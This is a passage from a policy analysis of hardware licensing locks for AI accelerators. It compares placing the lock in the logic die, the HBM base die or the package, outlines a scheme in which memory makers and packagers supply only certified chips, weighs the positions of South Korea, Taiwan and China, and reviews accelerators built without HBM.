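Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mainly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. The design work could be a bigger obstacle than the area, because engineers would have to put several blocks on every important data path without slowing the chip. Petrie also recommends auditing the final layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

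Renewal requires some data to leave the chip. With 1,000 blocks and 16 bytes per random number, each request would contain 16 kilobytes. That is very little, but some operators keep their data centres off the internet to prevent leaks, and they may object to any regular outgoing message they cannot interpret.

### How close these designs are to working

Petrie's security blocks are still only a design. The 2025 paper estimates their size from published circuits and does not report a prototype. In April 2026, Ansari judged hardware off-switches technically plausible but said they had no working prototypes. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose pause plan includes offline licensing, also acknowledge that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

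Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the companies began in early 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031, and the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

A firmware version could be ready sooner. In 2024 Petrie estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that a manufacturer could add it to existing chips through an update. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has most of the necessary features, such as a check that blocks unauthorised or outdated firmware. But someone with physical access to the chip could defeat this version more easily, and Petrie presents it as a stopgap until a hardware version is ready.

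### What a base die could block

No published design puts operating licences in HBM. Petrie's 2025 paper comes closest. One line in a table suggests that security blocks could go in the logic layers of an HBM stack because those layers are hard to reach. The analysis of base dies below is therefore inferred from research on memory controllers and from announced products.

A conventional base die does little. *DL-PIM* (2025) describes its main parts as the interface to the logic die, an area for the vertical connections, and some test circuits. TrendForce describes HBM3E base dies as simple pass-throughs for signals. The memory controller is still on the logic die.

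Every read and write passes through the base die, so a lock there could cut the logic die off from the model's weights. The simplest way would be to stop passing on commands from the memory controller on the logic die. Slowing a standard stack would be harder, because the controller is set to receive data at a fixed time after each command and would treat late data as an error. If the controller were in the base die, it could accept fewer requests per second.

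*Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) models moving the controller from the logic die to an HBM4 base die. The complete controller and its new link to the logic die add 7.06 square millimetres to the base die, including 4.93 for the link. The controller and its storage use about 0.5 watts. Each memory access takes 20 to 23 nanoseconds longer, mainly because messages have to cross the link in both directions.

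In their model, the hottest memory die in a 16-layer stack warms from 85 to 89.5°C, which is below the 95°C limit. A more efficient link would make the stack cooler than it was before the move.

Yogananda and Li did not model a licensing mechanism, but their figures help show whether one would fit. A thousand of Petrie's security blocks contain 40 million transistors. If the base die's process fits 30 million into a square millimetre, a plausible density for a 12-nanometre-class process, the blocks would take up about 1.3 square millimetres. At the power density that Yogananda and Li assume for logic, they would use about 0.2 watts and warm the memory by less than half a degree. The actual power use and warming should be lower, because the blocks would be idle most of the time.

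The delay should also be small, because a base die could verify signatures in the background and each memory request would need only a quick check that some allowance remained. Space, power and delay are therefore unlikely to rule out a lock in the base die.

### Refusing memory or slowing it

Slowing the memory would be a weak penalty. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 running typical language-model calculations and restricted one part of the chip at a time. Cutting memory bandwidth to an eighth reduced performance by 34 per cent during prompt processing and 51 per cent during text generation. An owner could make up for these losses by using about 1.5 to 2 times as many accelerators.

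Under the roofline model, a program limited only by memory bandwidth would have lost 87.5 per cent of its speed, so other parts of the chip must also have limited the simulated programs. A lock that slowed memory would have to cut bandwidth much further to approach the 1 per cent fallback that Ansari describes, so blocking access completely would be simpler.

The logic die offers better ways to slow a chip. In the same simulations, cutting the capacity of its main shared cache to an eighth reduced prompt processing by 80 per cent, and making that cache eight times slower reduced text generation by 80 per cent. Ma, Forzani and colleagues estimate that each of their proposed controls would need at most roughly 10,000 extra storage circuits. They assumed that nobody could alter the hardware, so their results don't show how hard the controls would be to remove.

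Memory transfers would also be an uneven way to measure an allowance. The logic die performs about one operation for every byte it reads when a model generates text for one user, but it can perform hundreds per byte in training. Eight HBM4 stacks running at full speed would use up a licence for 10¹⁸ bytes in about 17 hours in either case, but the licence would allow hundreds of times as much arithmetic in training. An authority concerned mainly with training would do better to count operations on the logic die.

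### Reaching designers who do not cooperate

The strongest argument for the base die is that a lock in a standard HBM stack could work even if the accelerator's designer didn't want it. The stack would start locked and has no network connection, so the accelerator's logic die would have to pass the stack's random number out and the licence back in. If the designer left out this route, the memory would never unlock.

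The lock would also apply to accelerators made at a foundry other than TSMC, as long as they contained HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. It would not affect stacks that the designer had already stockpiled, or stacks bought from a maker outside the scheme.

Public-key signatures would make the lock easier to manufacture, because neither the memory maker nor its foundry would need to hold a secret. The memory maker would build the authorities' public keys into every base die and could still ship the same stack to any customer.

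The authority would have trouble telling which accelerator it was licensing. A licence request from a memory stack would identify at most the stack, not the logic die next to it. An owner could also falsely claim that the stack was in an approved data centre. The authority would need a record of which stacks went into which accelerators, and the packager is the first company that could supply one. Even with that record, the authority would need inspections or some way to verify a chip's location.

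### Who would control a custom base die?

Custom base dies could make a lock easier to build but less independent of the designer. In August 2026, Nvidia announced NVHBM, which moves the company's own memory controller from the logic die into the base die. Nvidia plans to use the technology in future GPUs. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) describes it as an extension of existing custom HBM and an attempt by Nvidia to shape how other companies' AI chips connect to memory.

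Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, is the first outside customer, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack*. An Amazon accelerator could therefore contain an Nvidia-designed base-die controller. Any licensing mechanism Nvidia added to that controller would also be in some of its competitors' accelerators. Those competitors might not want Nvidia to control a part that could stop their chips, even if only governments held the private keys.

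Memory makers are also considering other functions for the base die. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM* describes a design that performs part of a model's calculations there. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* includes security algorithms in a speculative list of features Micron might offer, but these could just as well encrypt the customer's data as enforce a licence.

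The South Korean outlet iNews24 reported in October that Nvidia had asked all three memory makers to have TSMC produce the NVHBM base dies on its 3-nanometre process. If they agree, a lock in NVHBM would depend on TSMC, as a lock in most logic dies would.

It is not settled who will lead the design work. Yoon Ji-won, a researcher at the South Korean university KAIST, told iNews24 that memory makers still mostly lead and that chip designers make requests. She thought that could change if customers began designing most of the base die, leaving memory makers to focus on the DRAM dies above it. A government that wanted memory makers to install a lock would have more influence while they still controlled the design.

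### A security chip or enclosure in the package

A packager could place a small security chip beside the logic die in the same step that attaches the HBM. The chip would exchange random numbers and licences with the authority and let the accelerator start only with a valid licence. The H100 NVL already has a separate security device that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start, but it does not check for an operating licence.

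A separate security chip would be useful only if the logic die could not run without it. The logic die's designer would have to build in this dependence, for example by making the die wait for a signed message that only its own security chip could produce. If the packager added a security chip to an accelerator whose logic die did not need one, the owner could bypass it.

The most developed proposal of this kind is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). As Ansari describes it, an extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases its secrets or blows tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Its operating licences could require approval from all or most of a set of governments.

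Ansari thinks one enclosed processor would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it would also be a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much an accelerator would slow down if all its data passed through that processor. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and think strong physical protection could take several years.

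An enclosure would also make data centres harder to run. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a sealed box could obstruct the powerful cooling accelerators need and would prevent technicians from opening the hardware to repair it. A false alarm that permanently disabled a chip would be much more expensive than a delayed licence.

Ansari argues that the right goal is reliable evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no hardware can resist every attack. This could work in a declared data centre, where an inspector would eventually notice a damaged enclosure. It would not help with a smuggled accelerator that no inspector sees, so the enclosure would need to disable the chip automatically.

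### Comparing the three locations

Adding locks makes it more likely that an honest owner's accelerator will stop by mistake. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, every lock renews its licence daily and one renewal in a million fails. With one security chip per package, there would be a failure about every ten days. With a lock in each of eight HBM stacks, there would be almost one a day, and with a lock in each of 1,000 blocks per logic die, about 100 a day. Retrying would probably fix many of these failures, and licences that lasted several days would leave time to retry. But large training jobs use so many accelerators at once that even rare failures could interrupt them.

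The table gives judgements about each location. The base-die column assumes a standard stack unless it mentions a custom one.

| Question | Logic die | HBM base die | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would install the mechanism? | The accelerator's designer would include it and the foundry would make it | The memory maker, or the customer that designed a custom base die | The packager would add a security chip; the packager or final assembler would fit an enclosure |
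| Who would hold the keys? | The authorities would hold the private keys | The authorities would hold the private keys | The authorities would hold the private keys, but the packager might have to load secrets linking the chips |
| What would happen if it failed and locked? | Calculations would stop or give wrong results | The logic die would lose a stack, which would usually crash the job | The accelerator would stop, and a false tamper alarm could destroy it |
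| How closely would it be bound to the logic die? | Very closely, because it is part of the same silicon | Loosely, because the same logic die could work with unlocked memory | Closely only if the designer made the logic die depend on it |
| How developed is the idea? | Detailed designs, no hardware prototype | A one-line suggestion | Outline designs, no working prototype |

Pairing the memory with the logic die would bind the two more closely. During packaging, each logic die and its stacks would store matching keys, and the die would run only with those stacks. This would stop an owner from substituting memory without a lock, but the logic die would need new circuits, so its designer would have to cooperate. Only a lock in a standard HBM stack could work without that cooperation, and a designer could avoid it by finding enough memory without a lock.

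## Could HBM or packaging be refused to chips without a licensing mechanism?

A government could leave the licensing mechanism in the logic die and have memory makers and packagers supply only accelerators that include it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, a Secure Chips Agreement among the countries that produce all the latest AI chips. Its members could require security features in every chip, including a processor that needs a regularly renewed certificate. The scheme below would have memory makers and packagers enforce such a requirement. It combines existing export rules with proposals for chip registers, and no government has adopted it.

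### How the scheme would work

1. The designer sends a regulator the final layout of the logic die and its firmware. The regulator's engineers check that the mechanism is there and that no important part of the chip can work without it. They then issue a certificate tied to a digital fingerprint of the layout file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. To buy HBM, the designer gives the memory maker the certificate number and the number of chips it plans to make. The memory maker confirms both with the regulator and ships numbered stacks straight to the packager.
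3. The foundry states which certified layout it used. The packager records how many dies and stacks arrive, how many it joins and how many it scraps.
4. The packager or a test company switches on each finished chip without an operating licence to confirm that it refuses to run, then tries again with a valid one. The regulator enters the chip and its first owner in a register.
5. The regulator compares the records. If dies or stacks are missing and nobody can explain why, memory makers and packagers stop supplying that designer.

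The test would add little work. TrendForce's shipment forecast implies about 13 million accelerators with eight HBM stacks each in 2026. If the test took ten seconds per chip, four machines running all year could check nearly all of them. The register is also practical. Scher and Thiergart think a regulator could set one up in less than a year, with each chip's owner and location updated at every sale.

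### Which steps US rules already include

| Step | Closest existing rule | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the design | BIS approves chip designers | The regulator would inspect each design |
| Sell HBM only for certified designs | HBM licences depend on the destination and the buyer's headquarters | Supply would depend on the chip, whoever bought it |
| Confirm dies and stacks | Approved packagers attest to an approximate transistor count | Packagers would match each die to a certified layout |
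| Test and register chips | Foundries report quarterly sales to authorised designers | Someone would test every chip's lock and register the chip |
| Stop supply after a discrepancy | License Exception HBM does this for very old memory | The rule would cover all current HBM |

Certifying that a chip has a licensing mechanism would be the biggest change. To approve a designer, the Bureau of Industry and Security and other agencies look at the company's ownership, its compliance record and whether they need to visit it. They do not examine its circuit designs, so an approved company could design an accelerator with no licensing mechanism.

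A regulator would need chip engineers to review designs, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. But four companies buy most HBM, and each introduces only a few new logic dies a year, so about a dozen reviews a year would probably cover most of the supply.

### Chips sold at home

A US cloud company can buy Nvidia's best accelerators from a domestic seller without an export licence. The gatekeeper scheme would have to cover those chips too. Otherwise a designer could get HBM for a domestic version without the licensing mechanism, and smugglers could later take those chips abroad.

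The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority from a 2018 law that, as BIS quotes it, sets a policy of restricting exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. That seems a poor basis for regulating American data centres. However, nearly all HBM crosses a border before packaging, often from South Korea to Taiwan. BIS's foreign direct product rule for advanced chips covers destinations worldwide, so BIS could try to require an export licence for these shipments and grant it only for chip designs certified to include the licensing mechanism. Accelerators used in American data centres would then have the mechanism too.

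US chip companies might challenge this in court, arguing that it is really domestic regulation. It would also cover less of the supply as production moved to the United States. Li, Anderson and colleagues note in *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck* that SK Hynix received up to $458 million in US funding for an HBM packaging and research plant in Indiana. An HBM stack finished there and packaged at Amkor's future Arizona plant might never leave the country.

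Congress could settle this question with a law on domestic sales, but the Chip Security Act would not be such a law. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers only chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic audits of the buyer's premises could count as one, so an accelerator could comply without any new circuits.

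Before the bill was introduced in 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned rules to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. But the bill as introduced required only a study of time-limited licences, as Foster explained in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

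Foster thinks licences are most necessary in countries the United States only partly trusts, but also useful at home. If an American owner stopped reporting what it did with a large cluster, the government could raise the matter when the licence came up for renewal.

### What a packager can verify

A packager can count dies, measure them and check which foundry made them, but this would not show whether they contained a licensing mechanism. BIS avoided a similar problem in the foundry rule by relying on the manufacturing process and the transistor count.

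The digital fingerprint would let the foundry confirm that a file is unchanged without having to understand it. The foundry would compare the fingerprint of the file it used with the one on the certificate. The packager would then rely on the foundry's statement, so its own check would add little if the foundry was honest.

The packager would be more useful if the foundry were outside the scheme. It could refuse every die that arrived without a statement from a participating foundry, without knowing anything about the circuits. This would stop a designer from having unlocked dies made at a foundry such as China's SMIC and then sending them to TSMC or ASE for packaging, but the designer could still use a Chinese packager.

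Switching on the finished chip would reveal a missing or broken mechanism, but not a secret command that bypassed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this one of several severe, unsolved problems with on-chip security, and suggests that extensive design disclosure and hardware checks might address it. Inspectors could pick dies at random on the packaging line, then take them apart and photograph the layers, as Petrie recommends. The packaging line is a good place for this because a foundry would not know in advance which dies inspectors would choose.

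Designers would probably resist showing complete layouts to a regulator, especially one that shared them with other governments.

### What a memory maker can verify

A memory maker knows even less about the chip than a packager does, because it receives an order and never handles the logic die. TSMC had the design when it made dies for Sophgo and still did not realise they were for Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware. SK Hynix would have had little chance of working this out from an order for memory.

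With certificates, SK Hynix would only have to check that they were valid and that the order was within the approved quantity, rather than judge the customer or the chip. But the same HBM can go into many accelerators, so a valid certificate would not show where the stacks ended up. A designer could order 100,000 stacks, put 80,000 into 10,000 certified accelerators and the other 20,000 into 2,500 unlocked ones.

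To prevent this, memory makers could ship only to packagers, in batches that matched the number of certified dies waiting there. License Exception HBM already requires direct shipment. But packagers and designers like to hold spare memory, and without spares a late shipment could delay production. Custom memory would also make diversion harder. For example, a stack built around Nvidia's own controller would be of little use to a designer whose logic die could not work with it.

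The register would also have to include every package containing HBM, even those with little computing power, to avoid repeating the gap in current controls that smugglers have used.

### Changes after certification

Chip designers often revise a die after the first samples to fix a fault or improve the yield. Any revision would change the fingerprint, so the foundry would notice it but couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether it was harmless. The regulator would have to review the new layout quickly or delay production.

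Firmware is a more serious weakness because, if the mechanism depended on it, the designer could release an update after the sale that removed the mechanism. To prevent this, the regulator could require its own signature on each update as well as the designer's. The chip would also have to reject older versions, or an owner could reinstall one with a known flaw.

Foster points to another possible way round the mechanism, a debugging mode that bypasses the check on a GPU's firmware at start-up. Nvidia's public documents are unclear about whether its GPUs have such a mode, and Foster says that exported chips must not have one. A regulator would have to test for such modes during certification and make sure that nobody enabled them later.

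A lock built into the circuits would be harder to change. If the designer also wired the licensing authority's public key into the die, the certificate would cover both the lock and the key.

### How much independence each gatekeeper adds

A customer that deceived TSMC's foundry business would probably deceive its packaging business too, and pressure on the company to overlook a violation would probably affect both.

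Suppose the foundry's check misses one improper order in ten. If the packager's check also misses one in ten, and for unrelated reasons, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if the packager relies on the foundry's customer records, one false statement can get an order past both checks, and the share that gets through stays close to one in ten.

A check by a memory maker would be more independent because it would involve a second company and usually a second country. TSMC could not get HBM for an uncertified accelerator without deceiving SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, or persuading one of them to take part. However, all of these companies would rely on the same certificate, so a designer that hid a bypass from the regulator would pass every check.

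### What South Korea would gain and lose

South Korea matters much more to this scheme than it would to one based on logic fabrication, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM. If either company did not take part, designers of accelerators without the licensing mechanism could buy from it.

The United States could try to compel both companies, since they use US equipment. But inspectors would need access to Korean plants and records, which would be easier to get if the South Korean government supported the scheme.

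That support is uncertain because the two companies have large businesses in China. In August 2025 the United States revoked the authorisations that let them bring US equipment into their Chinese plants without individual licences. Li and colleagues, writing for a policy scholars' programme, argue that such sudden, unilateral changes will erode South Korea's cooperation. They recommend that Washington design the rules with Seoul and combine restrictions with investment.

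A dispute over SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, China, shows the problem. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes the company's plan to make more NAND, the flash memory used for storage, at the plant and use the revenue to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York. The Commerce Department has been reluctant to approve the US equipment needed for the expansion. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) adds that the delay also threatens the New York project because a US tax incentive expires at the end of the year.

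In the same dispute, Washington could approve some equipment for Dalian in return for checks on HBM orders, although that would weaken its controls on Chinese production. It could also use tariffs as a bargaining tool. The two governments are already discussing chip investment, which Wang (2026) links to US tariff policy in *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*.

The scheme itself should cost the memory makers little while HBM is scarce, and they have already lost most of their legal HBM sales to China. A valid certificate could even protect them if an order later went wrong, because they could show that they had checked it. Their main risk is that China would punish their other businesses.

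South Korea might be more willing to take part if it helped control the operating licences. Foster suggests giving keys to six countries and letting any four issue a licence. Under that rule, any three could block a renewal, and the United States could neither issue nor block one alone. He thinks other democracies would not accept a system in which a US president alone decided whose chips could run. The United States might be just as reluctant to give up that power.

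### What Taiwan and the chip companies want

TSMC might prefer certificates to the current rules. BIS wrote the foundry rule partly because companies had asked for clearer guidance on checking chips, and a certificate number is easier to check than a customer's description of its design. TSMC would lose few orders if its largest customers all obtained certificates. But it would have to let inspectors onto its packaging lines and share production records that it now keeps secret.

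Taiwan's government would have to decide whether foreign inspectors could work there and what happened to the records. Foster also wants the licences to keep working if Taiwan's government ceased to exist after a military attack, which is one reason he favours splitting the keys. That would reassure foreign chip owners, but Taiwan might be less enthusiastic about reducing other countries' dependence on its chip industry, because that dependence gives it some protection.

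The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, though they never put this in writing. Both statements concern tracking, which is much easier than building a lock that withstands tampering by the chip's owner.

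Nvidia has also begun to set conditions on its customers. Faisal reports that it will require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This is a good precedent for making supply depend on compliance, but Nvidia set the condition voluntarily and can drop it.

Chip designers could lose foreign customers if their chips had a lock. As Ansari points out, many states would object to a remote off-switch because it would give whoever controlled it power over them. If every accelerator with HBM from the three main suppliers had a lock, Nvidia, AMD and Google would not be at a disadvantage to each other, but Huawei could still advertise chips that no foreign government could switch off.

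### How China might respond

In 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, covered Beijing's claim that Nvidia's chips contained hidden means of access. A law requiring a licensing mechanism would make such accusations easier to believe and could lead China to ban the chips from its data centres.

China has also retaliated against earlier measures. The day after BIS issued the December 2024 HBM rule, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chip making and other industries. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. The Micron case is more relevant to a gatekeeper scheme because it shows that China will target a memory maker directly.

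China could do the same to SK Hynix and Samsung by restricting their plants or telling Chinese companies to buy ordinary memory from CXMT. After the Dalian dispute became public, China's state-run *Global Times* urged South Korean chip makers to resist American pressure. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had also attacked the chip measures in the US defence bill.

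The severity of any Chinese retaliation would depend on what the scheme took away. China cannot legally import most HBM now, so refusing it to uncertified Chinese designs would change little. Locks would matter more to Chinese companies that rent accelerators abroad, since the licensing authorities could shut those chips down. China would also have a reason to limit its retaliation, because banning ordinary Korean memory during a worldwide shortage would hurt Chinese electronics makers until CXMT could replace the Korean supply.

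### How long it would take

If memory makers refused uncertified designs before certified ones were ready, accelerator production would stop. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies starting in early 2027 would finish a hardware mechanism between mid-2028 and early 2031.

Locked chips would then need time to outnumber the older ones. If production grows by the same percentage every year and nobody retires a chip, chips made after a given date will outnumber all earlier ones once annual production has doubled. At 30 per cent growth, that takes about 2.6 years. TSMC's reported plans imply that packaging capacity will grow by 54 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent in 2028, but the number of accelerators should grow more slowly because packages are getting larger.

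If the number of chips grew by 30 per cent a year and every new chip had a lock as soon as the mechanism was ready, locked chips would become the majority 2.6 years later, between early 2031 and late 2033. At 10 per cent growth, this would take more than seven years. Retiring old chips would shorten these times. Because newer accelerators are faster, locked chips would provide most of the world's computing power before they made up most of its chips.

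The older chips would remain useful in the meantime. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that owners cannot add security mechanisms to many existing chips because these lack the necessary firmware. It also warns that new training methods can combine different types of hardware. A developer could add unregistered older chips to a registered cluster and exceed a legal limit on training without the regulator noticing.

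For this reason, the regulator should register chips without a licensing mechanism as well as those with one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes such a register, with random inspections to confirm that the owners of older chips still have them. It also proposes random inspections of chip factories to look for unregistered production. The register and the factory inspections could both start before the mechanism is ready.

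An early announcement would encourage stockpiling, as the 2024 HBM controls did, and buyers might have several years to stockpile unlocked accelerators. The HBM shortage would limit how many they could get, at least through 2027. If memory makers began reporting every stack as soon as a government announced the scheme, the regulator would at least know how large the stockpile could be.

Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated before the mechanisms are developed. Certified chips are unlikely to be ready before 2028. If CXMT has expanded as planned and improved its yields by then, a designer who refused to include a lock might be able to buy HBM from CXMT instead.

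## Which AI chips can be built without HBM or CoWoS?

A designer that could not get HBM could build an accelerator around other memory. In August 2026 Nvidia announced full production of an accelerator without HBM, although AI Frontiers called HBM "effectively mandatory" for high-performance accelerators. How well such a chip can replace one with HBM depends mostly on the task.

### When memory speed limits a chip

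In the roofline model described earlier, memory limits a program when its arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved) is below the chip's critical intensity, which is peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialised accelerator designs, gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3,352 gigabytes per second. The chip's critical intensity is therefore about 590 operations per byte.

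Suppose a chip runs a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights of one byte each. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second limits it to about 48 tokens per second. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with ordinary graphics memory, has about 1.8 terabytes per second and is limited to about 26. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs only two operations per byte it reads, and the H100 uses about 0.3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

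Batching, or serving several users at once, raises the intensity. With about 300 users, the weights alone would no longer limit an H100, but the chip would still have to read each user's key-value cache, the stored working data for the conversation. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes after 128,000. With those caches, 3.35 terabytes per second would allow at most:

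| Length of each conversation | One user | 32 users, combined |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 47 tokens per second | 960 tokens per second |
| 128,000 tokens | 30 tokens per second | 74 tokens per second |

Batching multiplies output by 20 in short conversations but only by 2.5 in long ones. (All but the first case would need more memory than one H100 has. Extra chips would add bandwidth too, but the ratios would stay the same.)

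Reading a prompt depends much less on bandwidth. With a 1,000-token prompt, the chip uses each weight for 1,000 tokens, so the intensity is about 2,000. An H100 logic die with only 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth would have a critical intensity of 1,100, so by this measure it would read the prompt as fast as a normal H100. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an Nvidia A100 reading 4,000-token prompts and found that the chip left about 97 per cent of its HBM bandwidth unused.

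Some steps in prompt processing still depend on memory bandwidth. *SPAD* simulated an H100 with 40 per cent less bandwidth and found that it processed prompts 17 per cent more slowly. In the A100 simulations described earlier, cutting bandwidth to an eighth reduced prompt-processing speed by 34 per cent.

Ma and Patterson compare reading a prompt to training, since both process many tokens at once. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state. That is about 1.1 terabytes for the 70-billion-weight model, but a designer can spread it over many chips.

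### Keeping the model on the logic die

SRAM on the logic die is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon. Nvidia obtained its SRAM accelerator, the Groq 3, through a $20 billion deal with the start-up Groq in December 2025. According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth. A rack of 256 chips has 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5.

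Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the Groq 3 at 3,431 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion parameters, against 870 for the next-fastest public service. The comparison favors the Groq 3 because it handled one request at a time on a private system, while the other services shared their hardware among customers. The model is also small and needs about 62 chips at one byte per parameter.

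According to 3DTested (2026), Samsung makes the Groq 3 on a 4-nanometre process. An accelerator can therefore avoid HBM, CoWoS and TSMC's logic factories. A licensing requirement enforced only at TSMC and the HBM makers would not cover the Groq 3, even though it is an American company's product.

Nvidia sells the Groq 3 to work alongside its HBM accelerators. Jon Peddie Research describes two ways to divide the work. In one, Rubin GPUs read the prompt and the Groq chips generate the answer. In the other, the GPUs also store the key-value cache and handle attention, the part of each layer that uses it. Amir (2026) reports in *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* that AMD has formed a partnership to split inference in a similar way.

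Cerebras makes its WSE-3 chip from a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, point out that 44 gigabytes is not much more than one 12-layer HBM3E stack holds. They estimate that the parts for one system cost $450,000, and the wafer alone uses about 25 kilowatts. TSMC makes the wafer, but Cerebras does its own packaging, so a rule covering TSMC's packaging lines and the OSATs would not apply to it.

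*How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses Kimi K3, a Chinese model with about 3 trillion parameters, as an example. At four bits each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes. Cerebras would put them on 59 wafers, leaving room for the caches. By Xie and colleagues' estimate, the parts would cost about $27 million. Six Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights in 48 stacks of HBM4, while 3,000 Groq 3 chips, or about 12 racks, would be needed to hold them.

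The hardware is expensive but fast. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of this kind. SemiAnalysis reports that the next Cerebras system, the CS-4, doubles memory bandwidth but still has 44 gigabytes of memory per wafer.

Cerebras wafers can also train models. A post on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki says separate servers store the weights and send them to the wafers, which return corrections. In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras claims a record of large-scale training and says many customers have trained models over ten times faster than on GPUs of the same generation. These are the company's own claims about its product, and its largest contract, with OpenAI, is for inference. Xie and colleagues put the wafer's real 16-bit speed at 15.6 petaflops, about the same as 16 H100s. TSMC can cut dozens of H100 dies from one wafer, so Cerebras gets much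 less arithmetic from the same amount of silicon.

### Graphics memory and phone memory

Graphics cards use GDDR memory, and phones use LPDDR. Both come as separate chips that manufacturers can solder to an ordinary circuit board, so neither needs an interposer.

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemExplorer*, compare the main types:

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Energy to read one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
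| HBM4, one 12-layer stack | 36 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 2.2 picojoules |
| GDDR7, one chip | 3 GB | 128 GB/s | 5.6 picojoules |
| LPDDR6, one package | 16 GB | 173 GB/s | 3.75 picojoules |

Matching the bandwidth of eight HBM4 stacks would take about 125 GDDR7 chips or 93 LPDDR6 packages. The logic die does not have room for that many, because memory connects along the die's edges, and Wu and colleagues note that designers usually reserve only two edges for memory.

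GDDR memory suits prompt reading. Wei and colleagues used four Tenstorrent Blackhole cards, GDDR-based chips that cost about $1,300 each, to read prompts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Together the four cards were 33 to 38 per cent faster than one A100 on prompts of up to 4,000 tokens and 19 per cent faster at 8,000. At 16,000 tokens and above, the A100 was faster by less than 7 per cent. In the full system an A100 generated the answers, because Wei and colleagues consider GDDR too slow to do this alone. The A100 dates from 2020, so a comparison with a newer GPU would be less favourable to the Blackhole cards.

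Nvidia had planned a GDDR accelerator for processing prompts, the Rubin CPX, but Tom's Hardware reports that it dropped the chip from its roadmap because of the Groq deal. Nvidia had little need for the chip because it had plenty of HBM, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what a company without HBM would do.

LPDDR offers less bandwidth but much more capacity. Schilling's *LPDDR6 for AI Accelerators* reports a system design from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, with 576 gigabytes of memory and 3.1 terabytes per second of bandwidth. This is nearly the H100's bandwidth and seven times its capacity, but Cadence has not shown a finished accelerator. With this design, the 70-gigabyte model could generate up to 44 tokens per second for one user, and reading memory at full speed would use about 93 watts, compared with 55 for HBM4.

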